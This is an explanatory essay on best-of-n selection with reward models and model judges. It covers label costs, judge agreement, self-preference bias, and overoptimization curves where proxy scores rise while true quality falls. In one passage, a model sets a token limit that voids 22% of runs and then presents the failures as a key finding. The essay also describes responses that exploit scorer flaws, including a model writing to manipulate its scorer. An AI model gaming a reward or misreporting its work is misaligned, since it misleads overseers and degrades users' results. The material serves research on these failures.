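A reward model improves little from training on pairs it already orders correctly and with confidence. Active learning uses the model trained so far to choose which pairs to label next.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, choose pairs whose winner is still in doubt. For each unlabeled pair, their method estimates the gap between the two scores and a range of plausible values for that gap. If the whole range lies above or below zero, the winner is clear, however wide the range is. Otherwise, the method measures how far the range would have to shrink to exclude zero:

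remaining uncertainty = half the width of the range − size of the estimated gap

The program sends human judges the pair with the largest value, updates the reward model, and repeats. In this invented example, it picks the pair of emails.

| Pair of responses | Estimated gap | Plausible range | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two poems | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Two recipes | 0.2 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
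| Two emails | 0.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 |

Choosing only by the widest range would pick the poems, although their winner is already clear, while choosing only by the smallest gap would pick the recipes, about which the model has less left to learn.

In theory, the possible saving is large. Zhao and Jun analyse d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. If the program always labels the pair with the widest range, the number of labels grows like d/ε², because it keeps returning to pairs it has already settled. With their method, the number grows like d + 1/ε². For 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200. The actual counts also depend on constants and logarithmic factors, and the example is built to favor the method.

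Zhao and Jun tested their method on Anthropic's public collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained only the last layer of a small reward model, requesting labels in batches of 50. Their method gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than five alternatives, including random choice. They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the selected responses, and both gave higher average scores with Zhao and Jun's method than with any of the alternatives. Some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and no people judged the selected responses.

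Near-ties may not be the best pairs to pay people to judge if the aim is selection. Confusing two almost equally good responses does little harm, and people's votes on such pairs are the least consistent. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every pair correctly because they think it should capture the relative quality of all responses, but best-of-n needs only the winner. A method designed for best-of-n might collect more labels on high-scoring responses and ignore close contests between poor ones.

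Active choice doesn't reliably save labels in practice either. Hakimi and colleagues tried four methods of choosing which comments to label, with up to 530 labels for each, and none reliably beat random choice. They had already filtered the collection to comments about immigration, so even a random comment was likely to be relevant. Active choice probably helps more when most available examples are uninformative.

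### Sending only some cases to people

Developers can also reserve human judging for the prompts on which the automatic scorer is least certain. *CoAnnotating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal of this kind, divides labeling between people and a language model according to how uncertain the model is.

With a reward model, the simplest rule is to have a person decide when the gap between the two highest scores is small. Suppose the threshold is 1. Below that, the Bradley-Terry model gives the leading response less than a 73% chance of being preferred. On the train question, Scorer 2 gave 1.9 to C, the friendly answer with the wrong time, and 1.2 to A, the correct one. The gap is 0.7, so a person sees both and can choose A. Scorer 1 put A ahead by 1.2, so A goes straight to the user.

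If 200 of 1,000 prompts fall below the threshold and three people vote on each, the total is 600 judgements, or $402 at $0.67 each. Full knockouts among 64 candidates for all 1,000 prompts would cost $42,210. The saving depends on the scorer being uncertain when it is wrong. If Scorer 2 had rewarded C's tone even more and given C 3.9, the gap would have been 2.7 and nobody would have checked the answer.

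Asking people to settle disagreements between two scorers would catch that mistake, because Scorer 1 picks A and Scorer 2 picks C. This method fails when both scorers have the same weakness, which is common among language models. People therefore also need to check a random sample of the cases on which the scorers are confident and agree. If 5% of those selections are bad, a sample of 100 will contain at least one of them more than 99% of the time, though it is too small to measure the error rate precisely.

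### Using a model as the judge

The largest saving comes from replacing people with a model judge. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 per preference label when GPT-4o compared solutions to school mathematics problems in early 2025. At that rate, a knockout tournament among 64 solutions would cost about 7 cents, and comparing every pair would cost $2.22. But $0.0011 covers only 440 tokens at the price they give of $2.50 per million, so judging long responses, or reasoning at length before each verdict, can cost many times more.

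Hakimi and colleagues compared human and model labels for detecting hostile comments. GPT-5.2 labels cost about $0.001 each, and human labels cost $0.083. Small classifiers trained on about 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. This may be because there were more than six times as many model labels, rather than because they were more accurate. The advantage also depended on asking the model the same two questions that people answered, instead of a single question about hostility. The researchers still used human labels to compare the classifiers. The study concerns hate speech, so it doesn't show how well a model would choose between two good responses.

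Cheap language model judges can agree poorly with people. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) measured how often Qwen2.5 models matched people's verdicts on pairs of chatbot responses. The verdict could be either response or a tie, so random guessing would match a third of the time. With the same basic prompt, agreement rose from 36% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 45% at 7 billion and 50% at 72 billion. Judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters did no better than a rule that always picks the longer response.

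Better instructions can improve a language model judge, but testing them also costs money. Salinas and colleagues searched 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings for about $2,000. They estimate that the search would have cost about $2 million with the methods of two popular leaderboards, which have each judge rank many language models. The low price depended on checking each judge against human choices that others had already collected. The search tried every combination on a ninth of these comparisons, the best third on a third of them, and the best ninth on all of them, which takes a third of the judgements of a full search.

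People can judge much more accurately than models when quality is hard to verify. In 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton introduced TASTE, a test of whether a model can identify which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. They estimate that an experienced researcher would be right on 77% of the 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60%. If these rates held in every round of a knockout among four proposals, the researcher would find the best one 59% of the time and the model 36%, compared with 25% for a random pick. The human figure is uncertain. Anthropic gives 83% for a more common measure of agreement, but that measure covers only 50 of the pairs.

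### Testing whether a model can replace people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure for deciding whether a model is good enough to take over. It needs no answer key, only a small set of human judgements:

1. At least three people and the model judge the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen examples.
2. Set one person aside. On each example, compare how well the model and that person agree with the remaining people.
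3. Find the share of examples on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus ε, an allowance for the higher cost of human work.
5. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

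Suppose we set Ann aside. The model agrees better with the others on 12 of 100 comparisons, Ann does on 18, and they do equally well on 70. The model therefore does at least as well as Ann on 82% of comparisons, and she does at least as well as the model on 88%. With ε = 0.2, the model succeeds against her (p ≈ 0.006). With ε = 0.1, it does not (p ≈ 0.23). A model can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the choice of ε can decide the result. A developer should set ε before seeing the data.

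Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, using six models and four ways of prompting them. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed. That is a lenient standard with so many combinations of model and prompt, but the models were from the generation of GPT-4o, and newer ones might do better. Giving the judge examples generally helped, while asking it to reason step by step did not bring a similar benefit.

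With three people and 100 examples, the test takes 300 judgements, fewer than five knockout tournaments among 64 responses would take. For best-of-n, the examples should include pairs of high-scoring candidates, because a model that judges random pairs well may still judge these pairs badly. The test measures only how well the model's judgements match people's, so it can't detect mistakes that the model and people share.

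### Models that prefer their own work

A model judge may also favor its own text. A developer who uses one to avoid paying a human reviewer could end up keeping the model's draft over a better one by a person. This matters most where models' work is still worse than people's. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

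A model can misjudge its own output. In an earlier pilot of these tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then wrote a report that presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge with the same misunderstanding would probably rate that report highly.

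A model's preference for its own output isn't a bias if that output is better. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models favor their own judgements, and those of related models, even after researchers account for quality. Their own text may be more familiar to them, or they may write in a style that they also rate highly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

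A judge model's bias toward its own text matters less for best-of-n when the judge wrote all the candidates. A general bias then raises every score and may leave the order unchanged, although a bias toward a particular style can still favor some candidates. The risk is greater when a person or another model wrote some of the candidates, or when the judge decides whether its own best response is good enough to skip human review. A developer who plans to use a judge in either of these ways should include work by people and other models in the examples for the alternative annotator test, because examples written only by the judge can't show whether it undervalues work by others.

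## How much selection helps before it starts to hurt

Overoptimization begins when adding candidates still raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. In the train question, for example, if Scorer 2 picks the response it scores highest from every possible group of n candidates, the average winning score rises with n, but the average true reward peaks at n = 2.

| n | Average winning score, Scorer 2 | Average true reward |
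|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 2.0 |

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the same thing, under the name "hacking threshold", for any selection method whose strength depends on one number, such as n, if increasing that number raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model. The threshold is the value, if there is one, beyond which the true reward falls. For Scorer 2, it is n = 2.

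Diminishing returns are a different and milder problem than overoptimization. With an ideal scorer, going from 64 candidates to 1,000 helps less than going from 1 to 4, but it still helps, and the only drawback is the extra compute. Past the hacking threshold, a larger n is a mistake even if the extra candidates take no compute. A gap between score and quality isn't overoptimization by itself either. If the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, the user still gets a better response than they would without selection.

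Proxy scores keep rising past the point where more selection starts to hurt, so finding that point requires measuring the true reward at several values of n.

### Reddit summaries judged by people

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used human labelers to test how much selection helps. They sampled summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters and selected the best of up to 2,048 with four scorers: the word-overlap metric ROUGE, their two final reward models, and an earlier reward model trained on about three quarters as much data. The quality of summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a lower level, and seemed to fall much faster afterwards.

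Separate figures on agreement with labelers suggest that ROUGE reached its limit so early because it becomes less useful for choosing between summaries as they get better. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only on human-written examples. On summaries from the better model trained with human feedback, it agreed on about 50%, which is no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed on 62%.

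The clearest decline came from reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different penalty for moving away from the starting model. Labelers then compared the results with human-written reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, human preference fell further behind the reward model's predictions until the two were anti-correlated, meaning that a higher predicted preference went with a lower actual one. One model had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the starting model. The final models they recommended had divergences of 14 and 18 nats, and best-of-2,048 has at most 6.6.

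Those KL figures make best-of-n look safer than it is, since reinforcement learning also changes a model in ways that don't affect the reward. When Stiennon and colleagues compared the two methods at the same average proxy reward, labelers found the summaries similar in quality. Best-of-n probably hurts quality less mainly because sampling can't reach proxy rewards as high as training can.

Curves like these are expensive to draw with human judges. Each point takes about 2,400 judgements to estimate a preference share to within two percentage points, which costs about $1,600 at $0.67 per judgement. Testing ten values of n for each of ten reward models would cost about $160,000.

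### Replacing people with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost in 2022 by using a large reward model in place of people. Most later measurements of overoptimization follow their design:

1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treat its score as the true reward. This is the gold reward model.
2. Sample pairs of responses to the same prompts and label the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons and kept 10% of them for testing.
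3. Train proxy reward models on the rest. Theirs had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Sample n candidates from the base model, select one with a proxy, and record both its proxy score and its gold score. In the largest run, n reached 60,000.

The gold reward model is deliberately much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, and that the difference in size imitates this limitation.

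One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table lists the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected, most of them paraphrased.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
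| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

At n = 10, the correct answer has the highest proxy score, but larger samples include wrong answers that the proxy scores higher. The gold score jumps up and down because this is a single prompt. Averaged over many prompts, it rises smoothly to a peak and then declines.

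### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the averaged curves for best-of-n:

R = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold reward over a single response, in standard deviations of the gold score. The numbers a and b depend on the proxy. Multiplied out, the formula is R = a√KL − b·KL. The loss, b·KL, is small at first, but it grows in proportion to the KL divergence while the first term grows only with its square root, so the loss eventually cancels the first term.

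The slope of R with respect to d is a − 2bd. It is positive at first and reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward peaks at a²/(4b). At that point, the loss cancels half of the gain.

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25 nats. Solving log n − (n − 1)/n = 6.25 gives n ≈ 1,400. The table compares this proxy with a worse one with b = 0.4.

| n | KL, in nats | Gain with b = 0.2 | Gain with b = 0.4 |
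|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.15 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 1.22 | 0.31 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1.22 | −0.42 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With the better proxy, overoptimization mostly wastes computation. Best-of-64 already achieves 92% of the maximum gain, and best-of-60,000 is still about as good as best-of-80. The selected response would become worse than a single unselected one only past d = 5, or about 200 billion candidates.

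With b = 0.4, the gain peaks at n = 12. It is gone by n = 1,400, and beyond that a single unselected response would be better. Doubling b has lowered the peak n by a factor of more than 100, because the KL at the peak is a²/(4b²) and n grows exponentially with KL. An n that is safe with one reward model can therefore be far too large for another. Choosing a smaller n loses comparatively little of the gain, since best-of-16 is nearly optimal for the worse reward model and still gets 79% of the maximum for the better one.

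Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment with 60,000 candidates, and it predicted the new results well. The test was a smaller extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d rose only from 2.4 to 3.2. This matters little for best-of-n, since few developers will ever sample more than 60,000 candidates.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger n. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss on held-out pairs only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693). Training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

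The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for base models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger model gained less from selection. If this holds generally, a developer who moves to a larger base model and keeps the same reward model can also keep the same n, but two sizes are not much evidence for that.

### Whether the curve can turn more than once

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design with openly available models. Their gold reward model was trained on human preferences, the proxies had 44 million parameters, and the data contained 12,600 responses to each prompt. They trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either correct labels or a quarter of the labels wrong. In some runs, the gold reward again rose and then fell.

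A curve that follows a formula like that of Gao and colleagues can change direction only once. Khalaf and colleagues present a more general theorem that, for best-of-n and any bounded true reward, the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. This is too broad as stated. Suppose a response is good if its proxy score is in the top 0.001% or between the top 1% and the top 30%, and bad otherwise. The selected response is then good 29% of the time with one candidate, 88% with ten, 1% with a thousand and nearly always with a million, so the curve changes direction twice.

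The result holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, which seems a reasonable description of many scorers. As selection gets stronger, the true reward then either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

Yano and colleagues show that when every response is either right or wrong, selecting from two candidates gives better results than using one exactly when the scorer ranks a right response above a wrong one more than half the time. With many candidates, the results depend instead on which responses get the very highest scores. High accuracy on pairs therefore shows that selection will help at first, but it can't show how many candidates it takes before adding more makes the results worse.

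### How reinforcement learning compares

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula, with its own values of a and b:

R = d(a − b log d)

Here the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). The loss grows more slowly with d than for best-of-n, because log d grows more slowly than d. The formula can't be right for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

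Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence from the base model than best-of-n did, both to improve the responses and to make them worse. Best-of-n always selects from the unchanged base model's responses, so its KL divergence grows only with log n. Each reinforcement learning step modifies the model left by the previous step, so the changes build up.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when we compare them at the same proxy reward, as they did to the labelers in 2020. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. In the WebGPT project, best-of-n improved the answers more than reinforcement learning did, so reinforcement learning's higher peak may depend on the task, on how well the developers tune the training, or on the use of a gold reward model in place of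 people.

### How far more preference data raises the peak

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b change with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for the best gain that any method could achieve. If the true reward has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, then

gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

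K is the KL divergence from the base model and M is the number of comparisons. The theoretical model assumes there is a large pool of possible responses and that a share p of them could answer any given prompt.

The bound is the lower of two limits. The first, σ√(2K), is the most that any selection can gain with K nats, even with a perfect scorer. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM could answer the prompt at hand. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so at best the scorer can find the top one of those 2pM. The best of 2pM Gaussian draws lies about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

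Suppose p is 1% and M is 50,000, so that 2pM = 1,000. The data then support about 6.9 nats of selection, equivalent to choosing the best of about 2,700 responses, and a gain of at most 3.7σ. Stronger selection leaves this limit unchanged, so the limit caps the peak gain but doesn't explain the later decline.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter model, paired them, and had the gold reward model label the 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. Each proxy then selected from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward across the values of n they tried.

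The table shows how well four formulas fit these peaks for the smallest proxies. The last column shows how many comparisons would double the gain from 600, if the gain were exactly proportional to the formula.

| Formula for the peak gain | R² | Comparisons needed to double the gain |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 130 billion |
| log M | 0.990 | 360,000 |
| √M | 0.803 | 2,400 |
| M | 0.571 | 1,200 |

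The first row follows because doubling √(log M) requires multiplying log M by four, and 4 log M = log(M⁴). To double the gain, we therefore have to raise the number of comparisons to the fourth power. (In the full bound, the quantity raised to the fourth power is 1 + 2pM.) The whole range of the experiment, a 500-fold increase in data, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

We shouldn't take the figure of 130 billion literally, because the fitted curves include a constant as well as a multiple of √(log M), so the measured gain can double sooner or later than the formula alone implies. For the smallest proxies, the data also can't separate √(log M) from log M, and under log M, doubling the gain would require only squaring the number of comparisons. With noisy labels, log M fits these proxies slightly better. The two larger proxies favor √(log M) with noise-free labels. The experiment rules out growth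 in proportion to M or √M much more firmly than it establishes the fourth power.

Aouad and colleagues varied M by changing the number of prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The slow growth therefore applies to datasets with many comparisons per prompt. A dataset with one comparison for each of 300,000 prompts might behave differently.

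### What a gold reward model can't show about people

The main weakness of these experiments is that the gold reward model also makes mistakes, and a response that exploits them counts as an improvement. In the riddle example, the gold model gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so by its standard the answer at n = 30,000 was the best of all, though anyone who knows the riddle would disagree.

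The gold reward model and the proxies may also share mistakes. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, all of them were versions of GPT-3, and the researchers warn that correlation between reward models could keep the results from carrying over to people. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate responses with a certain flaw, selecting those responses won't lower the gold score. People who dislike the flaw would then see quality decline earlier than the curves suggest.

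Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their design measures how the proxy differs from the labels, but not how well the labels reflect what people want. Human labelers sometimes choose a response that only appears to do what they asked, and a proxy that matched their choices perfectly would favor those responses too.

Adding noise to the labels makes the experiments only somewhat more realistic. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels from the Bradley-Terry model, 33.6% of them changed, and the peak gain still grew at about the same slow rate. Such random errors average out as the data grow, but if most labelers prefer confident answers, the proxy learns that preference more accurately with every comparison. A gold reward model also has a single set of preferences, while real users' preferences differ. A given n may be past the peak for users who want short answers and still below it for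 those who want long ones.

When Yano and colleagues checked selected solutions to problems with known answers, accuracy also fell at large n in some cases, especially with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. The decline is therefore not just an artifact of gold reward models. Together with the human judgements from 2020, this makes the general shape of the curve credible. The values of a and b, and the n at which the curve peaks, are much less likely to hold for human preferences. Aouad and colleagues leave testing their own law on human preferences to future work.

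A developer can test for a decline by asking people to compare responses selected at two values of n. Smaller declines take more judgements to detect. Suppose one standard deviation of quality corresponds to two points of Bradley-Terry score. For the proxy with b = 0.2, people would prefer best-of-1,400 to best-of-60,000 at most about 54% of the time, and it would take roughly 500 judgements to distinguish that from an even split. For the proxy with b = 0.4, they would prefer best-of-12 to best-of-1,400 up to 78% of the time, which a few dozen judgements would reveal.

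## Why the highest-scoring response can be a bad one

Best-of-n selects for the scorer's errors as well as for quality. The argument that enough selection will eventually make the answers worse has three premises:

1. The scorer makes mistakes.
2. It overrates some unusual bad responses so much that they outscore every good one.
3. The base model occasionally produces such a response.

If all three premises hold, a large enough pool will almost certainly contain one of these responses, and best-of-n will return it. The first is safe to assume, since even the best reward models and judges get some comparisons wrong. Whether the other two hold depends on the scorer and the base model.

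### The winner's curse

Scoring errors alone make the winning score misleading without making the winning response bad. When bidders in an auction each estimate what an item is worth, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Khalaf and colleagues point out that it also affects best-of-n. The highest-scoring response probably owes part of its score to an error in its favor.

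Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise and both are Gaussian:

expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)]

The proxy gain is how far the winning score lies above the average score. If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of the proxy gain is a gain in true reward. The table shows the gains in standard deviations of the true reward.

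| n | Proxy gain | True gain | True gain with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

With n = 64 candidates, the chosen response's score improves by 3.3, but its true quality improves by only 1.7. The true gain still rises with every extra candidate. Noisier scores would make it smaller but wouldn't stop it from rising, so noise of this kind can't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured at large n.

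A developer can correct the winning score for noise by multiplying its gain over the mean by the share of score variance that comes from differences in true reward. If all candidates have equally noisy scores, this correction leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-n already makes the best choice. The order can change if the scorer is less reliable for some responses than for others. Suppose the true reward has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One response scores 2 with a noise variance of 1, and another scores 3 with a noise variance of 4. Their expected true rewards are 2 × 1/2 = 1.0 and 3 × 1/5 = 0.6, so the response with the lower score is the better choice.

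### A rare flaw that always wins

Suppose the scorer with equal variances also has a flaw. One response in 1,000 has a feature that puts its score above all others, but its true reward is three standard deviations below average.

| n | Chance that the pool contains a flawed response | Average true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.05 |
| 64 | 6% | 1.37 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −1.05 |

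The average true gain peaks at roughly 60 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the selected response is on average much worse than a single response sampled without selection.

Pairwise accuracy would hardly reveal this flaw, because only 0.2% of random pairs contain a flawed response.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The noisy scorer and the flawed one both illustrate Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law in 2018. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, also describes them, and Gao and colleagues apply them to reward models.

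| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, so a high score is partly luck | A response wins because an irrelevant phrase happened to raise its score |
| Extremal | The score tracks quality over the usual range but not outside it | Longer answers were better in the training data, but a ten-page answer is not |
| Causal | The score rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds no information |
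| Adversarial | The model that writes the responses manipulates the score | The model works out what the scorer rewards and writes for it |

The winner's curse is the regressional effect, which *Embedded Agency* calls the easiest type to deal with, because a statistical correction like the one above accounts for it. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the relation between score and quality can change sharply once selection reaches unfamiliar responses.

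Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their curves mainly to extremal effects, but they didn't test this separately. They expected no adversarial effects because they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer. They warn that their formulas may not hold for models strong enough to do so.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can also undo the benefits of selection if very large ones are common enough. The chance of an error larger than t falls at least exponentially as t grows when errors are light-tailed, as with Gaussian noise, but more slowly than any exponential when they are heavy-tailed. Very large heavy-tailed errors are therefore uncommon but not negligible.

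Suppose a response scores 10, and true reward is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors in the score have the same distribution, the most likely explanation is a true reward of 5 and an error of 5, because two deviations of 5 are far more probable than a single deviation of 10. If the errors instead follow a power law, so that errors above 2t are one-eighth as common as errors above t, the most likely explanation is a true reward of about 0.4 and an error of 9.6. At higher scores, the most likely true reward is even closer to the average, and for a score of 100 it is only 0.04.

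*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about a rule that keeps every response scoring above some threshold. This rule is close to best-of-n, whose winner usually comes from about the top 1/n of scores. Both results assume that the errors in the scores are independent of the true reward. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of the kept responses approaches the base model's average as the threshold rises, so the gain from selection disappears. If the errors instead have a tail thinner than any exponential, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without bound as the threshold rises.

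The paper by Kwa and colleagues is mainly about reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. If the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high average proxy reward by very rarely producing an extremely overrated response. The penalty doesn't prevent this because the KL divergence stays close to zero. The responses are then no better on average than the original model's. The paper's term for this outcome is catastrophic Goodhart.

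In these results, extreme selection is no better or worse than taking a random response. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this approach to errors that are not independent of the goal.

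Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly Gaussian. Heavy-tailed errors would normally show up in the scores, so this suggests the errors are light-tailed. However, a sample of that size has an 85% chance of missing a flaw that occurs once in 100,000 responses. Both reward models are also old now.

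Light-tailed errors are reassuring only if they are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exactly right about responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, but makes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2 on the middling responses in between. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet more than 500 middling responses score above 4 for every excellent one that does. However strong the selection, the average true reward of the selected responses never rises above 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit of this average at zero, but it is 1 because the better middling responses are more likely to reach very high scores.) They suggest that some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues' curves decline even though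 reward models look light-tailed.

### What real scorers overrate

Length is the best-known feature that reward models overrate, but newer models can have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A scorer that judged only correctness would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one just as often when the correct solution was wordier.

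All five failed this test. An older model built on DeBERTa usually preferred the wordy correct solutions to the wrong ones, but did no better than chance with the shorter correct solutions, so it was apparently rewarding length rather than correctness. Several newer models did worse with the wordy solutions, sometimes preferring a wrong answer to a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected.

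The same reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave the higher score to the one stated without doubt. On the train question, such a model might score "Leave at 14:15" above "I think it's 14:05".

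*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures reward models' biases towards other features that are easy to count: more paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt.

Model judges also respond to formatting. Soumik (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) showed five of them 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The table gives the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose. For 50 other pairs, in which a model had expanded an answer without adding facts, it gives the share for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

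| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

A preference for markdown is a bias only if readers don't share it. To check whether they do, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 of the answers. They picked markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude Sonnet 4, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. Soumik excluded a third person who had picked the first response every time.

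The human sample is too small for a precise estimate. Soumik gives a margin of 13 percentage points for the human figure, and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs. One of them was also the study's author, who could see which response used markdown. The gap for the two Gemini models is still large enough to be convincing, but the gap for Llama could be due to chance. Some of the preference may also be reasonable, since it was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where lists and headings can help, and weakest for creative writing. All five judges are from 2025 or earlier.

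*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that rich formatting and fake references sway human judges as well as models.

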